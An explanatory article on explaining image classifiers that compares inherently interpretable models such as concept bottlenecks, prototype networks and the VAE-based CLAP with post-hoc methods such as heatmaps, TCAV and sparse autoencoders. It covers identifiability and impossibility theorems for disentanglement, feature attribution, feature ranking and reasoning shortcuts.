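# Inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation methods for image classifiers

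## The two approaches and the three criteria for comparing them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to an image, such as a bird species to a photograph or a disease to a chest X-ray. Most are now neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic, and a network often has millions of them. The trained network can be accurate without giving a doctor or an engineer a reason for any one prediction.

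Researchers take two approaches to explaining image classifiers. Some build an inherently interpretable model, a classifier that computes its prediction from parts its designers intend people to understand, so the explanation is part of the model. Others train a classifier without this constraint and then apply a post-hoc explanation method, a separate procedure that produces an explanation of the trained classifier.

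The difference matters most when an explanation looks wrong. The explanation method, not the model, produces a post-hoc explanation, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out, and the explanation may misrepresent the model's reasoning. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) note in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* that an expert who finds the explanation unreasonable cannot tell whether the classifier or the explanation method is at fault. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued on related grounds against explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions. An inherently interpretable model removes the doubt about which is at fault for the steps a person can follow, but someone still has to establish that its parts are readable.

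### From pixels to a label

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the standard classifier as ŷ = g(f(x)) in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*. The image x is a grid of numbers. The feature extractor f turns it into a list of internal numbers called features, and the classifier head g turns the features into a label ŷ. The head is often a single layer that scores each class with a weighted sum of the features, so most of the difficulty in interpreting the classifier is in knowing what the features stand for.

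Some features do have a plain meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers, and for floppy ears and wheels in later ones. They also traced how the network builds one feature from others, such as a car from windows and wheels. They acknowledged that other researchers doubted whether such neurons detect what they seem to detect.

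The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property common to all of these. Such "polysemantic" neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network spreads features over shared neurons to hold more features than it has neurons. But polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with capacity to spare, and according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

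Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) remark in *MonoQPM* that inherently interpretable models often need post-hoc analysis. They studied QPM, an inherently interpretable classifier that typically assigns at most five features to each class and adds them up, so anyone can check which features count towards which class. When they trained it on a mixture of car photographs and CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, single features responded to both birds and cars. They had to split those features with a further procedure after training.

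### The families of methods

The best-known post-hoc explanation is the heatmap. An attribution method produces it by scoring each pixel's contribution to one prediction, for example by calculating how much a slight change to the pixel would change the class score. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses a late layer of the network to score coarser regions. In *xAI-CV*, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) note that the main limit of heatmaps is that a bright patch over a bird's head, for example, does not show whether the network detected a beak or just a light area. A counterfactual image gives more information about content because it shows a change to the original that would alter the classifier's output.

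A concept vector represents a concept, meaning a feature of an image that a person could name, such as stripes. In TCAV, the standard method, the user supplies images with and without the concept and fits a flat boundary between the two groups in the classifier's feature space. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and TCAV measures how the class score changes along it.

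A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list of concepts. It represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and people then try to name each feature from the images that activate it.

StyleGAN explanations use an image generator called StyleGAN. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate images that a second network cannot tell from real ones (Goodfellow, 2017, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*). StyleGAN has many internal controls over the image's appearance. The explanation method searches for controls that shift the classifier's output, and the user looks at the generated images to see what each control changes.

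Inherently interpretable models include the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts concepts and then predicts the label from them. In the original design, human annotators label the concepts in advance. A user can overwrite a concept score and see how the prediction changes. Prototype networks compare parts of a new image, such as a bird's wing, with stored examples called prototypes, and classify the image by similarity. Autoencoder classifiers compress the image into a small set of variables from which a second network can rebuild it, and predict the label from the same variables.

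The two approaches overlap. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models (CBMs), for instance, attach a concept layer to the features of a pretrained network.

### Variational autoencoders

Most of the autoencoder classifiers in question build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image x into a few latent variables z, called "latent" because they are part of the model and never appear in the data. The decoder produces an image from values of z. An ordinary autoencoder assigns each image a single list of values, whereas a VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution, as *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2025) explains. The encoder usually does this by giving a mean and a spread for each variable. The model then draws a value from each distribution and passes the values to the decoder.

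Training adjusts both halves together. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the quantity that training maximises, a lower bound on the log-probability of the images under the model. For one image it can take the form

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term on the right is high when the decoder, given latent values from the encoder, assigns high probability to the original image. The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q(z|x) differs more from p(z), a simple distribution that the designer usually fixes beforehand, such as a bell curve for each variable.

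To find out what a latent variable means, a person inspects a latent traversal, which is a row of generated images in which one variable changes and the others stay fixed. If the heart grows from left to right in a row of X-rays and nothing else changes, the obvious name for the variable is "heart size". One weakness of VAEs is that they tend to produce blurrier images than GANs.

The bound does not require a VAE to learn variables that a person could name. Suppose that two true factors, heart size h and lung shape l, generated all the differences between a set of X-rays. One VAE might learn the variables 3l and h, which differ from the true factors only in order and scale, a harmless change. Another might learn h + l and h − l. Its decoder can undo the mixing and rebuild every image just as well, but each traversal changes the heart and the lungs at once. The true factors are identifiable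 if the data, together with stated assumptions, rule out every solution of the second kind and leave only harmless changes such as order and scale.

### The comparison table

Taeb and colleagues compared five groups of methods on three criteria. The first three columns cover post-hoc methods, and the last two cover inherently interpretable models.

| Criterion | Pixel attribution and counterfactuals | Pre-defined concepts | StyleGANs | Existing VAEs and autoencoders | CLAP |
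|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning visually distinct features | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓* | ✓ |
| Global importance of predictive features | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Guarantees for concept learning and prediction | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

The asterisk means that existing VAE classifiers learn visually distinct features only with strong prior knowledge of the latent variables, or with labels for variables besides the class.

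The paper introduces CLAP, the only method with three ticks in the table, as an autoencoder classifier designed to recover the true concepts. It uses the table to compare CLAP with rival methods, and chooses the criteria for that purpose. Each mark is therefore a claim that still needs to be tested against proofs, experiments and users' judgement. The table has no column for concept bottleneck models, prototype networks or sparse autoencoders, although the criteria apply equally well to them.

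Features are visually distinct, or disentangled, when each one changes a single visible property of the image. This row concerns learning such features, so pre-defined concepts presumably get a cross because the user supplies them and the method discovers none. The criterion is about appearance, so a StyleGAN control that only lengthens a beak would satisfy it even if beak length had little effect on the classifier.

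In the guarantee row, a method gets a cross unless there are proofs both that it learns the right concepts and that it predicts well from them.

### Local and global importance

A feature's local importance is how much it affected the prediction for one image, and its global importance is how much it affects the classifier's predictions across the whole population of images. A linear classifier provides both without further work. Taeb and colleagues rely on this in their model, reading global importance from the weights and local importance from the terms that add up to the score.

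A hypothetical classifier detects a disease from two concepts, heart size and lung cloudiness, each measured in standard deviations from the average patient. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results, and subtracts 1 to get a score. It predicts disease when the score is above zero.

| | Weight | Value in image A | Contribution in A | Value in image B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
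| Heart size | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Lung cloudiness | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |
| Score | | | 0.7 | | 1.8 |

Heart size matters four times as much as cloudiness in the model overall, and it accounts for the prediction in image B. In image A, however, the heart is nearly average and the diagnosis is based on the lungs, so a doctor who knew only the weights would look at the heart instead of the lungs.

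The weights are comparable here only because both concepts use the same scale. Recording heart size in units half as large would double every value and halve the weight to 1.0, but leave the contributions unchanged. A model that recovers the true factors "up to scale" therefore preserves the local contributions, but its weights rank the concepts properly only after the concepts are standardised.

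In a deep network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others, so a single weight cannot summarize it. Taeb and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods, which typically explain such networks, cannot give meaningful global or local importance. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, which has a tick for global importance under pre-defined concepts. Importance can also still be estimated. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain trained classifiers of face photographs by calculating, both locally and globally, the probability that changing a concept would suffice to produce a given output.

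Papers also use "global" in different ways. In a classifier for several diseases, each disease has its own weights, and Taeb and colleagues call these weights global because they apply to all patients. Wan and colleagues use "global" only for the decision logic of the whole model, and use "semi-local" for explanations of what the images of one class have in common.

### What a guarantee may cover

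A proof about an interpretable classifier may concern its concepts, its predictions or its explanations, and a proof about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A guarantee about concepts, known as identifiability, means that the learned features are the true factors behind the images, up to order and scale. It holds only if the images were generated the way the proof assumes. Even then, the true factors may be hard for a person to name.

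A guarantee about predictions states that the classifier is accurate. Taeb and colleagues prove one for CLAP. Under their assumptions, the learned concepts give the same label probabilities as the entire image would. The classifier then does as well as any classifier could, though it may still make many errors if the images are ambiguous.

The remaining kind of guarantee concerns faithfulness, or how well the explanation matches the model's computation. *FACE* (2025) defines an explanation as faithful if the features or concepts it highlights are those the model uses to predict. One way to test this is to delete the highlighted concepts from the model's internal features and measure how steeply accuracy falls. Faithfulness guarantees can also be proved, including for post-hoc methods. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues,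 2026) considers methods that translate a classifier's features into concepts and back again. It proves that if this process reconstructs the features with little error, and the classifier head does not amplify small changes too strongly, the output computed from the reconstructed features stays close to the original output. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives faithfulness guarantees for descriptions of single neurons.

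Post-hoc methods get crosses in the guarantee row despite such results, because the row covers only concepts and predictions. Even a faithful explanation may use concepts that nobody can interpret. *FaCT* (2025) states this limit for the classifier it introduces, which breaks down every class score exactly into concept contributions. The VAE that learned h + l and h − l provides another example. A linear classifier on those two variables could predict as well as one on heart size and lung shape, and its contributions would add up exactly to its score, but a doctor would have no name for either variable.

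## What has been proved impossible

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data and better training are not enough, without further assumptions, to ensure that a VAE learns the separate factors behind its images. Trained on X-rays, for example, it might learn h + l and h − l instead of heart size h and lung shape l. Other theorems limit what heatmaps reveal about a classifier, how far anyone can rank correlated features, and what accurate predictions imply about whether a model's concepts are correct. Each theorem rests on assumptions and does not apply to a method that violates one of them.

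### Unlabelled images do not determine the true factors

Locatello and colleagues assume that the true factors take random values, independently of each other, and that a generator then turns those values into an image. An unsupervised method is given only the images, without class labels or measurements of the factors.

Suppose that heart size h and lung shape l are independent standard Gaussian variables, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a function D produces the X-ray D(h, l). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

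u = (h − l)/√2 and v = (h + l)/√2.

The variables u and v each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. Geometrically, the joint density of h and l depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating it doesn't change it.

A second function, D′(u, v) = D((u + v)/√2, (v − u)/√2), undoes the rotation and then applies D. If u and v are drawn from standard Gaussians, D′ produces the same distribution of X-rays as D. But raising u by 1 while v stays fixed raises h by 0.71 and lowers l by 0.71, so the heart and the lungs change together. A method that recovers h and l has found the true factors if D generated the images, but only mixtures of them if D′ did. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning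 of Disentangled Representations* that even infinitely many images are not enough to determine which function generated them.

The general proof covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, not only Gaussian ones. Rotating non-Gaussian factors directly would change the shape of their distribution. Two uniform factors fill a square, for example, and a rotated square is a diamond. The proof therefore converts each factor separately into a standard Gaussian, rotates, and converts back. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on every true factor because the rotation mixes them. Infinitely many rotations do this. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 about separating mixed signals.

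The argument is about what can be determined from images, whatever the model's architecture. It therefore applies not only to VAEs but equally to image generators such as StyleGAN, if they are trained only on unlabelled images.

The theorem allows any generator, so D′ might be a much stranger function than D. A method that favours the right kind of generator could therefore still find h and l. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs assumptions about both the model and the data. Class labels are another source of information, and CLAP relies on them to exclude the rotated solutions.

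*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that unlabelled images can be enough if the factors change the image in perpendicular directions. Write D_h and D_l for the lists of pixel changes that follow a small change in h and in l. They are perpendicular if their product D_h · D_l is zero, as it is when the two factors affect different pixels. For the rotated variables u and v, the corresponding product is

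(|D_h|² − |D_l|²)/2,

which is zero only if both factors change the image equally strongly. Otherwise the rotated generator breaks the condition and drops out. If the strengths are equal everywhere and the factors are Gaussian, the rotation survives, so the distribution of the factors still matters. The paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the impossibility theorem, but the two are compatible, since it supplies the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary.

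*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) covers a wider family of such conditions on the generator, including one that requires each factor to affect its own part of the image. Real images may not meet these conditions. Even a pair of factors as simple as the heart and lungs may not, because an enlarged heart hides part of the lungs on an X-ray.

The methods available in 2018 also did not find the right structure reliably. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets of mostly simple, synthetic images. The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors, and a model with poor settings could easily beat one with the best settings if it had a luckier random seed. Settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time. Some models separated the factors well,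 but the researchers found no way to identify them without already knowing the true factors.

### Identical heatmaps from models that behave differently

People looking at a heatmap often want to know how the prediction would change if a highlighted part of the image changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the most widely used attribution methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot be relied on to show this.

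Both methods compare the image x with a baseline b, such as an all-black image, and both have two properties that the theorem uses. A method is complete if its attributions φ add up to the difference in the model's output between the image and the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − f(b).

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

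Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which switch features from their baseline values to their values in the image one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [f(x with S and j switched) − f(x with S switched)].

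The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j, and p is the number of features. SHAP usually averages the result over many baselines from the training data.

For the model f = x₁x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 as it rises from 0 to 3 along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The Shapley value averages the effect of switching x₁ from 0 to 2 over the two orders in which the features can be switched. Switching x₁ first changes nothing because x₂ is still 0, and switching it second raises the output by 6, so the average is also 3. Likewise, x₂ gets 3 under both methods, and the two scores add up to the output of 6.

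These scores depend on the model's behavior everywhere between the baseline and the image, but the user is asking about changes near the image. The table below compares three models that differ only in how they treat one pixel, which has brightness 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. It shows the pixel's contribution to the class score at several brightness levels. The contribution changes linearly between those levels.

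| Brightness | Rising model | Falling model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (the image) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Attribution** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Brightening the pixel slightly raises the score in the rising model, lowers it in the falling model and leaves it unchanged in the flat one. Yet every complete and linear method gives the pixel an attribution of 0.5 in all three. Linearity means the other pixels can be ignored, and completeness then makes the attribution equal to the value at 0.5 minus the value at 0. If the three models treat all other pixels the same way and add up their contributions, the heatmaps are identical.

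The general proof works the same way. It fixes any behaviour near the image, then changes the model further away until the attribution reaches any chosen number. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same attribution, and a user who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any rule that infers the behaviour from the attribution, the worst-case chances of recognising each of the two behaviours add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

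The proof requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to include ones whose slope varies from place to place. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its attributions do show how changing an input would change the output. The proof therefore does not apply to the final layer of an inherently interpretable model that adds up weighted concepts, though it still applies to the network that computes those concepts from pixels. A heatmap for "heart size" can thus mislead in the same way as a heatmap for a disease.

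A worst case may also be rare among trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. On networks trained on three standard image datasets, both methods performed close to random guessing.

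Plain gradients are linear but not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the table they would be +1, −1 and 0. These values correctly describe very small changes, but a gradient can be just as misleading about larger ones. The safest way to find out what a change does is to make it and run the model again. Two extra runs, at 0.4 and 0.6, would distinguish the three models in the table. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This estimate assumes that the output never changes faster than the input.

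### Correlated features have no single ranking

Many users want a ranking of features by global importance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) set three requirements for such a ranking. It must be faithful, placing feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in the model; stable, staying the same when someone retrains the model; and complete, ranking every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether attributions add up.

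No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally good models order a pair of features differently. The proof is short. Suppose one model relies more on heart width and another relies more on heart area. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say width above area. A stable ranking then puts width first for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on area.

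Put this way, the result is nearly self-evident, because one list cannot match two models that disagree. Its importance depends on how often equally good models disagree, and correlated features make this common. If width and area always rise and fall together, a model can rely on either. Caraker and colleagues show that disagreement must occur when the two features play symmetrical roles in the data and swapping them in a model gives another model that training could have produced. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They also mistakenly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

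The theorem also applies to the weights of an interpretable model, because the proof does not depend on the method used to calculate importance. Suppose a linear classifier uses heart width and heart area as concepts, both standardised and almost perfectly correlated. One training run might give them weights of 2 and 0, and another 0 and 2. The predictions would be nearly the same, but a doctor who read the weights would conclude from the first model that area is irrelevant and from the second that width is. The contributions to a single patient's prediction would shift from width to area in the same way.

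Designers often make interpretable classifiers sparse, so that each class depends on only a few concepts, but this can make the problem worse. Caraker and colleagues analyse the lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. They assume that it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio of the kept feature's importance to that of a dropped one is infinite. In practice the lasso behaves this way mainly when the correlation is strong.

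Even so, an interpretable model still has an advantage here, because a hospital that uses one fixed model can read exactly what that model does from its weights. The hospital cannot conclude from those weights that the disease depends on width and not on area, or that next year's model will have similar weights.

A stable ranking has to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues average importance scores over many separately trained models, and features with symmetrical roles get closer to a tie as the number of models grows. A different penalty can have a similar effect within one model. Ridge regression, for instance, penalises the squares of the weights and gives two identical features equal weights.

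### Right labels from wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck model trained only on class labels must learn both its concepts and the rule that connects them to the labels. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that perfect predictions do not guarantee that either is correct.

The main example uses pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each labeled "odd" or "even" according to the sum of the two digits. The intended concepts are the digits, and the intended rule is to add them and check whether the sum is odd. But a model can classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. It then treats 3 and 8 as 1 and 0, gets a sum of 1 instead of 11, and still correctly answers "odd". This substitution gives the correct label for every pair, but a user who inspects the concepts will find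 a 7 classified as a 1.

This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model follows a correct rule but has learned the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one could cause harm in a self-driving car. Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", the car can stop at all the right times even if its "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians. If engineers later add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, the same confusion could make it drive on when someone is there.

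When the model also learns the rule, both parts can be wrong at once, which Bortolotti and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut. Suppose the training data contain every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then convert the digits to 0 and 1 as before and subtract the second value from the first.

| Digits | Correct label | Learned concepts | Difference |
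|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | even | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 7, 5 | even | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3, 8 | odd | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 8, 3 (absent from training) | odd | 0, 1 | −1 |

The model gets every training pair right by reading 0 as "even" and 1 as "odd". It fails on 8 and 3 because subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers. In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, trained models did learn such shortcuts.

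#### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues describe a model by a function α, which maps the true concepts to the learned ones, and a function β, which maps the learned concepts to a label. To count the shortcuts in a task, they count every pair (α, β) that gives the correct label for all combinations of true concepts in the training data, then subtract the pairs that are correct up to harmless changes, such as reordering the concepts or renaming their values consistently.

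Bortolotti and colleagues report 63 unintended solutions for a small case in which only the digits 0 to 3 occur, the training data contain all combinations, and the rule is fixed in advance. The model reads each digit separately, so α assigns each of the four digits a learned digit. The labels are correct if α keeps odd digits odd and even digits even, or if it reverses all of them, since two reversals leave the parity of the sum unchanged. Each digit has two possible values either way, so there are 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 32 options. Letting the model swap the two positions doubles this to 64, and removing the intended solution leaves 63.

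The count grows quickly with the number of digits, and even more quickly when the model learns the rule:

| Number of digits | Rule fixed | Rule learned | Rule learned, unused values ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| 6 | about 3,000 | about 4.5 × 10¹¹ | about 17,000 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | about 5.4 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

The third column makes the danger look greater than it is, because many of its rules differ only in how they treat concept values that the model never produces. The last column counts such rules as one. Even by that count, learning the rule multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 16 in the eight-digit case. These numbers are not probabilities, because training may favour some solutions over others.

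#### When shortcuts cannot occur

If the count is zero, every model that fits the label distribution perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, up to harmless changes. Bortolotti and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

- The image always shows the true concepts unambiguously.
- The true concepts always determine the label.
- The model never becomes more confident in a label by dividing its probability between concept values that lead to different labels.

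The last assumption fails for some concept models but holds for several popular designs.

Predicting the sum itself, rather than just whether it is odd, is one task with no shortcuts, provided that the model reads each digit separately and is trained on all pairs. If the model gave 3 and 5 the same learned value, the rule would receive the same input for (3, 3) and (5, 5). Their sums are 6 and 10, so at least one prediction would be wrong. Every digit therefore needs its own value, and the labels force the rule to add the digits correctly whichever values the model assigns to them. The same argument fails for odd and even sums because a digit added to itself is always even.

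Most tasks are closer to the odd-or-even case, since a diagnosis or a species name does not reveal the value of every concept. Designers can reduce the number of shortcuts by training one model on several tasks that share concepts, or by labelling the concepts directly. Under the theorem's assumptions, labelling every concept, as in the original concept bottleneck model, prevents the model from learning wrong concepts, but it can still learn wrong rules. If hearts and lungs always worsen together in the training X-rays, the rule can rely on either one and may fail on a patient with a large heart and clear lungs.

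## CLAP, a classifier designed to recover the true concepts

Labelling every concept is expensive, and it is impossible when the relevant concepts are unknown. Taeb and colleagues designed CLAP ("concept learning and prediction") for this situation, so it learns from images and class labels alone. They present a proof that it recovers the true concepts and predicts as well as possible from them. The part of the proof about concepts contains a false step, and the theorem can fail when there are only two classes. Stronger assumptions, which other researchers have studied, would repair it.

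### The assumed origin of the images

CLAP's model starts from the label. A disease changes some visible features of the body, such as heart size and lung shape, and these are the core features z_c. Other features, such as the patient's build or the type of scanner, affect the X-ray but have nothing to do with the disease. These are the style features z_s. A generator f* turns both into an image, which also contains random noise ε:

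x = f*(z_c, z_s) + ε.

Among patients with the same label, the core features are independent of each other, and each follows a bell curve whose mean and variance can depend on the label. The style features may be correlated with each other, but their distribution is the same for every label.

Real data can break these assumptions. If a disease ranges from mild to severe, the worst cases may have both the largest hearts and the most altered lungs, so the two features are correlated among diseased patients. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, the type of scanner depends on the disease and becomes a core feature. It would then be correct for CLAP to recover the scanner type, but doctors would not want a diagnosis based on it.

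A small example is enough to test the theory. It has two core features, both with mean zero, and no style features or noise.

| Label | Variance of heart size z₁ | Variance of lung shape z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 1 |
| Diseased | 4 | 9 |

A disease that makes some hearts larger and others smaller is artificial, but it keeps the algebra short.

### Two encoders and one decoder

CLAP trains two VAEs together. One of them predicts the label, and its objective is

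L_p = E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_c) + log p(z) − log q(z|x)],

where the average is over latent values z from the encoder q(z|x). The second term rewards a correct prediction of the label from the core features. The others are those of an ordinary VAE, except that p(z) is now a mixture with one Gaussian for each label. This encoder sees only the image, so a hospital can use it on new patients.

Taeb and colleagues argue that a VAE trained only on L_p may mix the concepts without predicting any worse. When they tried it on synthetic images, several true factors did change together in a single traversal. They therefore add a VAE whose encoder also receives the label:

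L_cl = E[log p(x|z) + log p(z|y) − log q(z|x, y)].

This is a lower bound on log p(x|y), the log-probability of the image given its label. The penalty now compares the encoder's output with the Gaussian for that label, in which the core features are uncorrelated. The second encoder cannot predict the label, because it takes the label as an input.

The two VAEs share a decoder, which lets the one used for prediction benefit from the one that receives the label. If the decoder gives a different image for each set of latent values, and there is no noise, only one set can reproduce a given image exactly. Both encoders must therefore output that set. After training, the user discards the encoder that takes the label as input.

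The full objective also includes a penalty on the number of latent variables in use:

L_CLAP = L_p + L_cl − λρ.

Here ρ counts the variables that affect the decoder, the classifier or both, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A core variable adds the same amount to the penalty whether it affects one or both. This discourages the model from using some variables to draw the image and others to predict the label, which happened when Taeb and colleagues removed the penalty.

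In the experiments, they replaced the count with a sum of weight sizes, which is easier to optimise. Unlike the count, this sum depends on scale. Doubling a concept's values and halving its weights leaves every image and prediction unchanged but halves its penalty. They also multiplied the prediction term by a factor between 10 and 200, depending on the dataset, and allowed 10 core and 20 style variables throughout.

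The researchers chose CLAP's settings by looking at traversals of the training images. A person who prefers traversals that change one property at a time adds information that the objective lacks, so a successful experiment does not show that the objective alone was enough to recover the true concepts.

### The stated guarantees

Lemma 1 is about the concept-learning objective L_cl. It has the following assumptions:

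- The images come from the model described above, without noise.
- The number of images is infinite, and training finds the exact maximum of L_cl.
- The model has the correct number of latent variables.
- The true generator and the learned decoder are continuous and one-to-one, so different latent values always give different images.
- For some pair of labels, the ratio of a core feature's variances under the two labels is different for every core feature and never equal to 1.

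According to the lemma, these assumptions ensure that the learned core features equal the true ones up to order and scale. Strictly, the lemma should also allow shifts, because the means are free parameters of the model. Taeb and colleagues extend the argument to noisy images, where the encoder recovers the right probability distribution over concept values instead of the exact values.

Theorem 1 covers the full objective. It allows the model to have more latent variables than there are true factors, with a penalty that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. It also assumes that the best possible classifier based on the true core features belongs to the class of simple classifiers that CLAP uses. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the two encoders agree, that the number of predictive variables equals the number of true concepts, and that these variables match the true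 concepts up to order and scale and give the same label probabilities as the whole image.

Taeb and colleagues present their treatment of an unknown number of factors as new, but *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (2020) had already proved a similar result for Gaussian variables. It showed that each true variable corresponds to exactly one learned variable, up to shift and scale, and that surplus learned variables encode only noise.

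### Why unequal variance ratios rule out a rotation

The labels rule out the 45-degree rotation, which in this example gives

u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂. Among healthy patients it is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so data from these patients alone could not reveal the rotation. Among diseased patients it is (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5. CLAP's model requires core features to be uncorrelated under every label, so it cannot fit the data with u and v as the core features.

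If the diseased variances were 4 and 4, the covariance would be zero under both labels and the rotation would still be possible. Giving z₁ and z₂ different variances is not enough to prevent this. If the variances were (1, 4) for healthy patients and (4, 16) for diseased ones, halving z₂ would turn them into (1, 1) and (4, 4), and the model could then rotate. Only the ratios of diseased to healthy variance matter, and here the ratio is 4 for both z₁ and z₂.

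The same reasoning excludes every other linear mixture. If the learned variables are rescaled to have variance 1 among healthy patients, any linear map from the true variables to the learned ones must be a rotation or reflection. The map must also keep the variables uncorrelated among diseased patients, where the true variables have variances 4 and 9. Because 4 and 9 differ, the map can only swap the axes or reverse their direction. A core feature's ratio must not equal 1 because style features have a ratio of 1, and the proof uses this difference to separate the two.

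### A curved map that the proof overlooks

To rule out nonlinear maps, Taeb and colleagues state that every continuous one-to-one map that preserves Gaussianity is linear. This is plausible for a map that must turn every Gaussian into a Gaussian. But in CLAP the map only has to do this for the labels' Gaussians, and the example has just two of them.

With one Gaussian, the claim is easy to refute. The density of the healthy patients is constant on circles around the origin, so rotating each circle by an angle equal to its radius, in radians, leaves the healthy distribution unchanged. The point (1, 0) turns by 57 degrees and (2, 0) by 115 degrees, so the map is not linear. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls maps that preserve a distribution in this way measure-preserving automorphisms. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable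 Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, explain how such maps can mix independent factors smoothly.

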